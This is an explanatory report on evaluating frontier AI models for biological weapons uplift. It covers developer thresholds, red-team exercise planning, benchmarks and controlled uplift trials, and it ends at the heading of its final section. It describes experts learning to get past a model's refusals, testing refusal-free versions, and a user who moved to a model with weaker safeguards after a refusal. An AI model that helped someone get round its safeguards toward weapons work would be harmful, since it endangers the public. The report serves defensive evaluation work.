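# Red-Teaming and Mandatory Incident Reporting for the Biological Risks of Frontier AI Models

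## The risk, and what each oversight tool can see

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Their training data includes scientific papers and online discussions of biology, so they can explain a laboratory protocol or suggest why an experiment failed. Biologists use that help to develop drugs and vaccines, but someone who wanted to make a biological weapon might use it too. Developers and governments have three main tools for judging how far that help would get such a person: red-teaming, incident reporting and external audit. Each tool draws on different evidence and misses different things.

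### Why biology

A general-purpose model could assist with many kinds of harm, including fraud and hacking, but developers give biology special attention. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, observed in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that every safety framework from a frontier developer mentions biological risk. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic gave two reasons for the attention to biology. An attack with a virus, unlike one with a bomb, could spread far beyond its first target. The material obstacles have also been shrinking, because synthetic DNA costs less than it did and standard laboratory equipment is easy to obtain.

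Besides information, an attacker would need materials, equipment and somewhere to use it, practical skill, and the time and persistence to repeat whatever fails. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (OpenAI, 2025) describes physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a barrier, though not an absolute one. An attacker who succeeded in making an agent would still have to release it effectively. The Aum Shinrikyo cult made the nerve agent sarin for its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway but released it far less effectively than it had planned.

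The dispute is about practical skill. Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, meaning technique that is hard to put into words and the parts of a protocol that nobody writes down. If a lack of tacit knowledge stops nearly every beginner, a chatbot's advice adds little danger. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), a paper from the think tank RAND, argues that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier. One of its cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, though chemistry is only indirect evidence about work with living organisms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates biological risk, later reviewed the transcripts of a 2025 laboratory trial with RAND. They found that models often gave the novices wrong advice, according to the summary in Homeland Security News Wire's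 *Our Picks*. A lack of tacit knowledge was therefore not the only thing holding those novices back, and bad advice will become less of an obstacle as models improve.

The risk also depends on motive. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, as Transformer noted in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, yet the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in its modern history. Steph Batalis of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology infers that people with the skill to carry out an attack seldom want to. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries about people who want to but lack the skill, which they could now get from a model. Both can be right. Which concern matters more depends on how many people have the motive and the persistence and lack only what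 a model could supply, and no test of a model can measure that number.

### Uplift, for novices and for experts

Uplift is how much better people do a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have, such as the internet. A model that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already has the textbook, even if the output looks alarming. Anthropic expects some uplift, arguing that the internet is full of contradictory information and that a website cannot help a person who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar process. Controlled trials test whether models give people this advantage.

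Misuse investigators use "uplift" more loosely. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), it means how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, in speed, scale and depth. Investigators have to estimate this from account activity, with no control group, so their estimates are not interchangeable with trial results.

Novice uplift and expert enhancement are different risks. Novice uplift brings a person with little training up to methods that specialists already know, which increases the number of people who could do a known kind of harm. Expert enhancement, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's term in *Risky Business*, helps trained people work more easily or go further. The greatest concern is that it leads them towards something new, because a new agent could make the worst outcome worse. When OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its coming models might reach a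 dangerous level, it was referring to novice uplift and was not necessarily predicting new types of weapon, as Axios reported in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025).

The cases have also depended on different software. Chatbots synthesise what people have already written. Biological design tools, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, make predictions about molecules nobody has yet studied in the laboratory, and they take expertise to operate. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Transformer that he expects AI agents to run such tools for users within a few years. If he is right, the two cases will become harder to tell apart.

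### Capability thresholds and where the newest models stand

A developer sets a capability threshold in advance as the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters, account monitoring and access rules that keep users from getting dangerous help.

OpenAI's threshold for the novice case is the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level in biology if it could provide "meaningful assistance to novice actors with basic relevant training" that would enable them to create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until it is confident it has sufficiently reduced the risk. The framework has one higher level, Critical.

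Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the models' tests and safeguards, briefly defines a threshold for each case. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it can functionally replace rare expert talent, which Anthropic regards as the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. High and CB-1 therefore describe roughly the same level of capability.

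A developer can turn on the protections tied to a threshold without having shown that a model crosses it. Anthropic first turned on its stronger protections with Claude Opus 4, in 2025, because it "could no longer confidently rule out" uplift to people with a basic technical background. Threshold definitions also change. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, so CB-2 verdicts from the spring and autumn may rest on different tests.

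By their developers' own ratings, the newest models from both companies are past the novice threshold and short of the next one:

- OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion GPT-6.2 Sol High for biology and chemistry in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) of 17 November. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubted that the models deserved Critical but was not confident that they did not.
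- Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1, in September, to have CB-1 capabilities and to fall short of CB-2, a judgement it held "with some uncertainty". It also treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities.
- Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic again decided against CB-2, and thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, while complaining that nobody outside knows what score would have changed the decision.

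These ratings describe what a model can do, which can differ from what the public gets. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, but its filters block most biology research tasks and pass them to an older model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Organisations doing biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. Similarly, OpenAI's biology model, GPT-Rosalind-6, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions, and only approved organisations can use it.

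GPT-Rosalind-6 shows how much a rating can depend on scoring. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the model answered 78.3% of the questions correctly on one test of hazardous biological knowledge when OpenAI gave no credit for refusals. OpenAI then counted every refusal as a correct answer, because safety training may hide what the model knows, and the score rose to 85.0%, above the indicative mark of 80% for High. With that adjustment, the model passed the mark on three of four evaluations, and OpenAI kept the High rating.

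The evidence on novel weapons is thinner and relies more on human judgement. In an exercise that thezvi quotes from the Mythos 5.2 card, most participants (13 of 16 in one scenario, 14 of 16 in the other) thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet graders have so far given no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the model apparently saved a great deal of time on plans that were still poor. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI asked two experts in pandemic science to try to draw new threat ideas out of a version without safeguards. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports their conclusion that the model struggles to combine known concepts into anything novel. This is mildly reassuring, but the experts were told to use minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate an adversary without specialist knowledge, so the result doesn't show what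 a skilled team could extract by steering the model.

### Three tools and their questions

Red-teaming is testing in which people play the part of an adversary to find out what harm a model or its safeguards would allow. Its question is what this model could help with. Most of it belongs before release, when the developer can still change the model or delay it. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra, which it describes in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), gives an idea of the pace. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered first findings four days later. It got updated versions on 6 November and handed in its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on the 17th. In those three weeks SecureBio found that an early version, with the external filters off, rarely refused requests in its test on evading screening. OpenAI supplied a new version that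 refused all of them. (Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.)

Biological red-teamers cannot watch the dangerous task succeed or fail. "You can't test biology end to end," Steph Guerra of RAND said in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, because nobody can run a study in which someone builds a weapon. A cybersecurity tester can let the model attack a simulated network, but the nearest equivalent in biology is slow and expensive laboratory work on harmless substitutes.

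Incident reporting covers what people are trying to do with a model and what has failed. It starts when anyone, including the developer's own staff, begins using the model, and continues for as long as the model is in use. An incident, in the ordinary sense, is an event in which a model or its safeguards contributed to harm or could have done so. Two narrower terms are "misuse event", which means any attempt by a user to get dangerous biological help, whether or not it succeeds, and "near miss", which means an event that could have led to harm but did not. The law requires developers to report only certain classes of incident, under its own definitions. Developers find incidents through monitoring. At OpenAI, for example, automated filters block a suspicious response and trigger a review, human reviewers step in when necessary, and the company may suspend the account or, in egregious cases,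 notify the police.

A developer can monitor only its own service, so it cannot track a user who moves to a competitor or runs a model on private hardware. The requests it records are also weak evidence of a user's purpose.

In an external audit, a body independent of the developer examines whether the developer's safety claims are true and whether it met its duties. An audit can take place before release, at regular intervals afterwards, or after an incident. Outside testing is narrower and supplies some of the evidence for an audit. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and the evaluation group METR all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release. An auditor would also check whether the system card reports such findings accurately and whether the safeguards the testers examined are the ones customers now encounter. System cards can contain small errors. Infobae reports that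 on 30 October OpenAI corrected a SecureBio result in the card for GPT-6 Astra from 61.6% to 59.2%, because Astra had been allowed to search the web during the test and the comparison models had not.

Outsiders without access can check much less. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* had to rely on public evidence. It pointed out that Anthropic's verdict depends on labour-intensive human exercises and that the newest automated test for CB-2 known to the reviewers dated from May, but it could not rerun the exercises or the test.

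### The public record of real attempts

No AI-enabled biological attack had taken place as of early 2026, according to Transformer. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an AI agent has started a weapons project by itself, procured biological materials or released a pathogen. Terrorists do use chatbots for non-biological purposes. In July 2026, University of Cambridge researchers described how Boko Haram militants had used several of them, including to design explosives.

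The closest thing to a public case file is a report Anthropic published in September 2026 on misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five biological cases, which *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) lists as three involving viruses and two involving toxins. The users were scientists, some with state funding or a link to a military institute. Some had used false accounts or intermediaries to reach Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Gounder names several of the pathogens, but The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic withheld the specific agents, the researchers' identities and their countries, partly because it was unsure of their aims.

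Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that it is impossible to determine how, if at all, this research was related to a state weapons programme. Hiding one's location may indicate secrecy, but an ambitious scientist might also do it to get the best available tool. Anthropic's wider search also supports some caution. Over 30 days, the company found roughly 35 biological research efforts linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, and it considered most of them ordinary civilian science.

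The five cases also involve trained researchers, while the thresholds that current models have crossed, High and CB-1, concern novices. Novices may be absent from the cases because they aren't trying, because their attempts are too crude to merit a case study, or because they use other models. The published record isn't detailed enough to tell which. In one of the five cases, Claude refused and the group took its request to a different model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic did not disclose which model that was or whether it answered.

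## Planning and running a biological red-team exercise

The public record contains few real attempts, so developers and outside researchers have to stage their own. Anthropic did this in 2023, and RAND published the results of a larger exercise in 2024. The weaknesses of both exercises show what a planner has to get right.

### Two early exercises

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes how the company and biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours over six months probing its model for harmful biological information. They first defined which information, in what combination, would be dangerous, and how accurate and frequent the answers would have to be. An attacker would need many correct pieces of information that fit together, so a single alarming answer was weak evidence of danger. The experts used a secure interface without the monitoring that Anthropic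 applies to public users, and they had to learn how to get past the model's refusals.

In most areas the model seldom gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level, but in some it often did. Anthropic thought that a model without safeguards could already help an attacker slightly more than the internet alone, and that the danger might become real within two to three years. Its view of uplift rested on expert judgement, because it reported no comparison group that had done the same work with only the internet. That comparison was among the experiments it still wanted to run. It also kept the detailed findings secret, so outsiders could check little.

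Mouton, Lucas and Guest's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* describes a RAND exercise in which twelve teams of three researchers played attackers planning a biological attack. RAND wrote four scenarios, each with a different attacker, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company, with its own aims and resources. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while the other two also had a language model, LLM A for one and LLM B for the other. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could work on it for up to 80 hours.

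Eight experts scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Four of them judged its biological feasibility, B, and four its operational feasibility, O. RAND combined the two into a viability score:

viability = √(B × O)

A plan that scores 3 on both halves gets 3 overall, while one that scores 5 on one half and 1 on the other gets only 2.2. The formula penalises lopsided plans because an attack fails if either half fails.

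Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and teams that also had a model averaged 3.30. The difference of 0.22 points had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. No plan reached the range RAND called satisfactory. RAND concluded that the language models of summer 2023 could not help with planning such an attack.

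The data support a weaker conclusion. RAND estimated that the exercise could detect a difference of about one point, so it could easily have missed help worth half a point. RAND also estimated that confirming a difference of 0.22 points would have required ten times as many teams. LLM A refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web, and RAND did not test a model without safeguards.

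Later studies kept the internet-only comparison but changed nearly everything else. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts, which included a version of Claude 3 without refusal training and found no significant uplift. It also cites Anthropic's 2025 report that people with Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as people without it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 novices and let those in the model group use several models at once, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, though participants did all the work on computers.

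RAND's result therefore describes the models of 2023 and is not evidence about today's. It is harder to tell how much of the change comes from better models, because the participants and tasks also changed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing uplift estimates across such different designs. As in the Mythos 5.2 exercise, faster work has not led to a workable result. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes tests in which biologists with PhDs wrote better protocols with Anthropic's models than with the internet alone, but every protocol still contained an error that would have made it fail.

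### 1. Write the threat model

A threat model describes who the imagined attacker is, what they are trying to do, and how much skill, money and time they have. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 is trying to make one of the most tightly controlled agents, and specialised laboratory technique is the main barrier. Testers should therefore check whether the model gives PhD-level advice on technique in a form such a group could use. The example has no time limit. A planner should add one, because a group with two years has time for many more failed attempts than a group with two months.

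STREAM is a standard for reporting benchmark results. McCaslin and colleagues caution that it is not sufficient for red-team exercises or uplift trials, but many of its 28 criteria also work as a planning checklist. One criterion is that the planner should write down, before anyone sees a result, which scores would count as evidence for or against the model having the dangerous ability. A developer that picks the cut-off afterwards can choose one that its model satisfies.

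The choice of attacker matters because different attackers gain different things from a model. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a lone actor mainly gains information and still has to carry out the work, while an organised group can pool its skills to act on the same information. Insiders can bypass verification and monitoring. States gain less relative to their existing capabilities, but even a modest improvement could have greater consequences.

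The most common mistake is to test one kind of user and apply the result to everyone. If a report gives a single uplift figure without naming a user group, the testers probably made this mistake. Planners with a scientific background may also overlook the parts of an attack that don't involve biology. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) found this gap in existing tests. RAND covered the non-biological parts by including security experts among its graders.

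### 2. Choose the method

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts biological evaluations into three methods: benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies. For planning purposes it helps to divide red-team exercises again, into expert probing of the kind Anthropic did and group planning exercises like RAND's. (The Forum lists RAND's study under both red-teaming and controlled studies.)

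| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | How a model compares with other models, and with experts, on fixed questions | Whether a person could make use of the answers |
| Expert probing | Abilities nobody thought to test for, and errors that only a specialist would notice | How much the model adds to other sources, or how a novice would get on |
| Group planning exercise | Whether a team can combine many answers into a coherent plan | Whether the plan would work in practice |
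| Uplift trial | How much difference the model makes to one group on one task | The effect on other groups, or on the dangerous task itself |

The Forum also sorts evaluations by what they cover: scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, and the ability to carry out processes automatically. It divides hazardous knowledge by stage, from the first idea for a weapon to its release. A planner can use these divisions to find gaps. If every test concerns the design of an agent, for instance, the results don't show whether the model would help someone acquire materials.

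Laboratory studies have to use harmless proxy tasks that require the same skills as weapons work, because making parts of a weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably breach the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Hindustan Times. Proxies can be misleading even in written tests. Ackerman and colleagues point out that the published literature on agents from past weapons programmes differs from the literature on harmless ones, so a model may do better or worse on the real subject than on the proxy. Their benchmark names real agents but has no answer key, which makes it less dangerous to circulate.

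At this step, people tend to claim more than their method can support, most clearly when they draw conclusions about novices from a test that no novice took. A small study can still be worth running if its aim is modest. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) had too few participants for a statistically significant result, but by watching people work, the researchers identified several points at which controls might limit misuse without blocking legitimate work.

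### 3. Screen with benchmarks first

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring method. Running an existing benchmark on a new model costs little, so it is a good first screen. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions that target tacit knowledge about troubleshooting virology experiments. In the usual format, each question comes with four to ten statements, and the test-taker must identify all the true ones.

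Zhang and colleagues report the human scores below. Hindustan Times gave the range for the latest models in May 2026.

| Who took the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5.1% |
| Experts, without language models | 22.2% |
| Novices with language models | 27.7% |
| Latest models on their own | 55–61% |

The experts' score looks surprisingly low, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and had to identify every true statement, which left little room for error. The results show that models know a great deal about practical virology, but not that a model could replace a virologist in the lab. Scores from different reports may come from different versions of the test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a 279-question edition but covers only 107 of the questions, because it leaves out the 172 that need images.

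*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) argues that a low score on an easy test is good evidence that a model lacks an ability, but a high score is ambiguous. McCaslin and colleagues describe a hypothetical test on which a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability. A score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence that the model has this ability and would call for further testing.

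A high benchmark score doesn't establish uplift because the user still has to get the answer from the model and act on it. On another SecureBio benchmark, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, Zhang and colleagues found that the best model scored 49.2% on its own, while novices using models scored 25.3%. Benchmarks also don't show whether novices can apply a model's advice over a long and complex task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) gives this limitation as a reason for laboratory trials.

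Sometimes a model's correct answer would not help an attacker. In one part of LAB-Bench, a general biology benchmark, models have to spot errors that the test's designers inserted into public protocols. Ho and Berg observe that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

Published questions can also spoil a test. Some of Zhang's participants found questions from LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early. That was also the test on which novices with models (27.8%) clearly beat the best model alone (21.1%). Zhang and colleagues credit the back-and-forth between person and model, but leaked questions could also explain the result. The simplest precaution is to search the web for every question before the exercise begins and replace any that turn up.

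SecureBio has moved beyond testing knowledge to testing whether AI agents can do practical computer work. Its paper *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes a benchmark that compares the agents with PhD biologists who can code. On well-documented procedures, the leading models matched or beat most of the biologists.

To follow the overall trend, SecureBio combines several benchmarks into one score, the Bio Capabilities Index. The index uses the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, and SecureBio runs each test with identical settings so that scores are comparable between models. The index has risen clearly with successive generations of models, but neither the index nor the benchmarks in it measure uplift. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, SecureBio expects no single clear line at which a model becomes dangerous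 in biology.

### 4. Recruit and vet the participants

RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone who knew language models. It also ran three extra teams with other mixes of expertise, all on the same scenario and with a model. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last of the 15. The third was highly experienced with language models but had no biological or operational expertise. It received the highest score, 5.24, and RAND attributed the quality of its biology mainly to diligent reading of the academic literature.

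The top score should be treated with some caution, because only four experts graded that plan and it did not go through the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The same reduction would have left it at about 4.7, below the best regular team's 5.11. Even so, the gaps between teams were much larger than the 0.22 points that RAND measured between the groups with and without a model. When results vary this much within each group, the scores probably reflect who was on the teams. RAND proposed using more teams and making their skills more uniform.

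A planner should also check that participants resemble the attacker in the threat model. Zhang and colleagues classed people as biology novices based on self-reported backgrounds, but some had experience testing or prompting language models, which may help them get more out of a model than a typical beginner would. Motivation is harder to match. Most of the participants who did the written tasks were staff on hourly pay with no bonus for good results, so they had little reason to cheat but also less reason to persist than a determined attacker would. If a report calls its participants "novices" or "experts" without giving criteria, readers can't judge how closely they resemble the attacker.

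The organiser should also vet participants' identity, affiliations and conflicts of interest before showing them any material, because they will find out which questions matter and how the model answers them. Vetting does not have to involve government clearance. RAND used no classified information and required no security clearances.

### 5. Choose the model version

The main measurement should use a helpful-only model, a restricted version without refusal training, because refusals can hide what a model can do, as happened with GPT-Rosalind-6 and for RAND's LLM A teams. An attacker who bypassed the safeguards would have the capabilities that the test missed. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many biological evaluations take place after the model's main training but before the developer adds safeguards.

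In its 2023 exercise, Anthropic switched off the monitoring but left the model's own refusals in place, so the experts must have spent some of their 150 hours overcoming them.

Extra training to remove a model's refusals can also make it perform worse. McCaslin and colleagues note that versions with safeguards have sometimes scored higher than versions without them, possibly for this reason, and they recommend testing both.

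Every score should be reported with the refusal rate, because counting refusals as wrong answers can make a model look less capable than it is. One sign of this mistake is a new model that scores below its predecessor, a pattern SecureBio has seen in its index and attributes to added safeguards. In one round of tests, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some sets. On the questions they answered, they did better than the model SecureBio was examining, though those questions may have been easier.

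The report should also name the exact model version tested. Developers often test an early version and release a later, more capable one. Outside studies can have a similar problem because commercial models change during a study. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through Zhang's data collection, and the researchers added it to the models participants could use. Only 11% used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results.

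### 6. Set the hours, tools and coaching

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Anthropic advised planning for more than 100 hours, since biology experts need time to learn how a model behaves. RAND gave its teams a two-page introduction to working with an AI assistant, including advice on writing prompts. It restricted them to English-language sources and a custom chat interface, and ruled out print material and the dark web. Such limits make the teams easier to compare, but each also makes the exercise less like a real attempt.

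Weak elicitation is the main danger at this step. A clear sign of it is that the model does better alone than participants do when using it, which happened on most of the benchmarks where Zhang and colleagues could make the comparison. Participants used the models poorly even though they did not trust them blindly. About 83% tried to verify what a model told them, and roughly half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. More coaching might have closed part of the gap. Organisers should use the threat model from step 1 to decide whether to offer it. Coaching is appropriate when testing what a skilled user could achieve, but not when testing what an average beginner would achieve.

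Logs and interviews also help. In RAND's debriefs, one team said it had gone back to Google because the model was hard to use even as a research assistant, a clear sign that the exercise was no longer testing the model. Zhang's participants recorded their best answer at regular intervals. On several tasks, the scores of those with models kept improving, while the scores of those without hardly changed. Scores that are still rising at the deadline suggest that the exercise was too short and that its result is a lower bound.

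### 7. Define the comparison

To measure uplift, the exercise needs a control group that has everything the other group has except the model. Keeping AI out of the control group's internet searches now takes some effort. Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use a search view without AI summaries, and their platform recorded every use of the models it hosted, but they could not rule out that someone had used a chatbot elsewhere. If a control group suddenly does well or writes in the style of a chatbot, organizers should check its browsing records.

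The comparison can also fail because the organisers give both groups the answer. On one long virology task, participants in Zhang's study received the key published paper along with the question. Those without models scored 58.2% and those with them scored 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that participants only had to read the paper instead of searching the literature, so the models had less to contribute. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer. The control group's high score was a warning sign, since novices without a model scored only 5.1% on the VCT.

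Planners should word the question so that any answer is possible. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. RAND's teams, for example, did slightly worse with a model. Random assignment and a large enough sample, both part of a controlled trial's design, matter just as much.

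### 8. Have independent experts score the outputs blind

Graders should have no stake in the result and should not know which plans involved a model. McCaslin and colleagues ask that reports state the graders' qualifications, number and recruitment, whether they worked blind, how many assessed each answer, and how they settled disagreements. They also want a statistic for agreement, such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. If a report gives no measure of agreement, readers can't tell whether different graders would have produced a different result.

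RAND's graders first scored the plans separately and then met for two days. For each plan, the grader who had scored it lowest spoke first, and the one who had scored it highest spoke next. Everyone then submitted a final score. Two of the eight graders worked for RAND, so the panel was not fully independent of the study.

Longer outputs need more than one score. Ackerman and colleagues had 15 experts rate a model's answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, safety, and how likely an ordinary user would be to accept the answer and stop looking. The last rating matters because a convincing wrong answer can lead people to pursue an approach that won't work. But each expert received between 200 and 400 answers, and planners of similar exercises should expect tired graders to become careless. An automated grader would be quicker, though language models sometimes favour answers from their own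 model family.

Removing names from the plans may not be enough to keep graders blind. In Zhang's study, answers from people with access to models were about 38 words longer on average and contained step-by-step lists much more often, so an experienced grader could have guessed their origin. A common template with a word limit would hide some of these differences. Organisers can also ask graders to guess which group each plan came from. If graders guess right much more often than chance, the blinding has failed.

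### 9. Protect the results

A successful exercise produces an information hazard, meaning information that could help someone do harm if it spread. Before the first session, the organiser should decide who may see the transcripts, where they will be stored and what will be published. RAND kept all its research on a protected network and never named the two models it tested. Ackerman and colleagues also withheld the name of their model, an open model that rarely refused, because naming it alongside its results could have shown attackers which model to choose.

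However, developers can keep too much secret. Ho and Berg looked at the trial of Claude Opus 4, in which Anthropic set a threshold of five times the internet-only group's score. That group scored 25%, so a participant would have needed 125%. Anthropic had not said whether scores could exceed 100%, so readers could not tell whether anyone could reach the threshold. Knowing the range of a scoring scale does not help an attacker. When a report omits details of this kind, the developer has probably withheld more than safety requires.

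When details really are dangerous, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer remove them from the public report and give them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute. The report would then include a statement from that body about what it saw.

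## Measuring uplift with a control group

An uplift trial randomly assigns people to work with or without a model and compares their results. Two public biology studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In one, novices answering questions on a computer did several times better with models than without. In the other, novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory and rarely completed the main sequence of tasks, and having models made no clear difference.

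### Random assignment and the choice of outcome

People who choose to use a model may be more skilled or more determined than people who don't, and simply comparing the two groups would then overstate the model's effect. Random assignment avoids this problem because the groups should differ in other respects only by chance, and researchers can calculate how large a difference chance would plausibly produce.

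OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early trial with GPT-4. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group, chosen at random, had only the internet. The other half also had GPT-4, and the biologists with PhDs got a version without refusals. Everyone did five written tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat. Each task concerned a different agent, so that no participant would learn a complete method.

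On a ten-point scale of accuracy, the experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. The study had five measures, five tasks and two kinds of participant, and running even 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false positive on average if the model had no effect. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 tests a result would need a p-value below 0.25%. OpenAI adds in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else.

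Whether GPT-4's effect was statistically significant therefore depended on how many comparisons OpenAI made. Pre-registration makes such choices visible because researchers file their plan before they see any results. The plan names a primary endpoint, the one outcome that will determine the study's main conclusion.

Standard statistical methods mainly guard against false alarms, but OpenAI argued that in this field a missed danger could do far more harm than a false alarm. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) agree in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* and want researchers to report p-values with and without the correction. GPT-4 is so old that the trial's figures are now only of historical interest.

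### Large gains on a screen

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect with models from 2025. Across eight sets of questions and computer tasks, they estimate that access to models multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. At an accuracy of 5%, the odds are 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying these by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, or an accuracy of about 18%. That is about three and a half times the original accuracy, although the paper describes the novices as 4.16 times more accurate.

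The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 2.63 to 6.87. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true value. Even at the lower end of the interval, accuracy would rise from 5% to about 12%.

On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 41.3%, compared with 10.4% for novices without them and 31.0% for experts without them. The largest gap, 77.8% to 16.7%, was on a coding task from a benchmark that combines biology with programming. Novices with models did better on every set except the long virology task, for which the organisers had provided the key paper. Refusals probably hindered few novices, since 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards.

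The evidence is weaker than one would expect from 57 participants, because six of the eight results rest on only ten of them. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned the 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, who typically did one long task each. The other ten answered all six sets of shorter questions, alternating between working with and without models. Each of them served as their own comparison, so differences in ability matter less, but ten people are too few to show how widely novices differ.

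The models often did better by themselves. On LAB-Bench, the best model scored 60.5% and the novices using models 42.2%. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every study measure people alone, the model alone and the two together, because two different ratios then become available:

uplift = (person with model) / (person alone)

synergy = (person with model) / (the better of person alone and model alone)

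On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored about half as high as the best model, so synergy was about 0.5. A novice who had copied that model's answers would have done better. In Zhang's data, participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

Novices were also overconfident. When they said they were completely confident in their answers, those with models scored about 45% on average, and those without scored about 35%. In a laboratory, misplaced confidence can waste days of work.

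### Smaller and less certain gains in the laboratory

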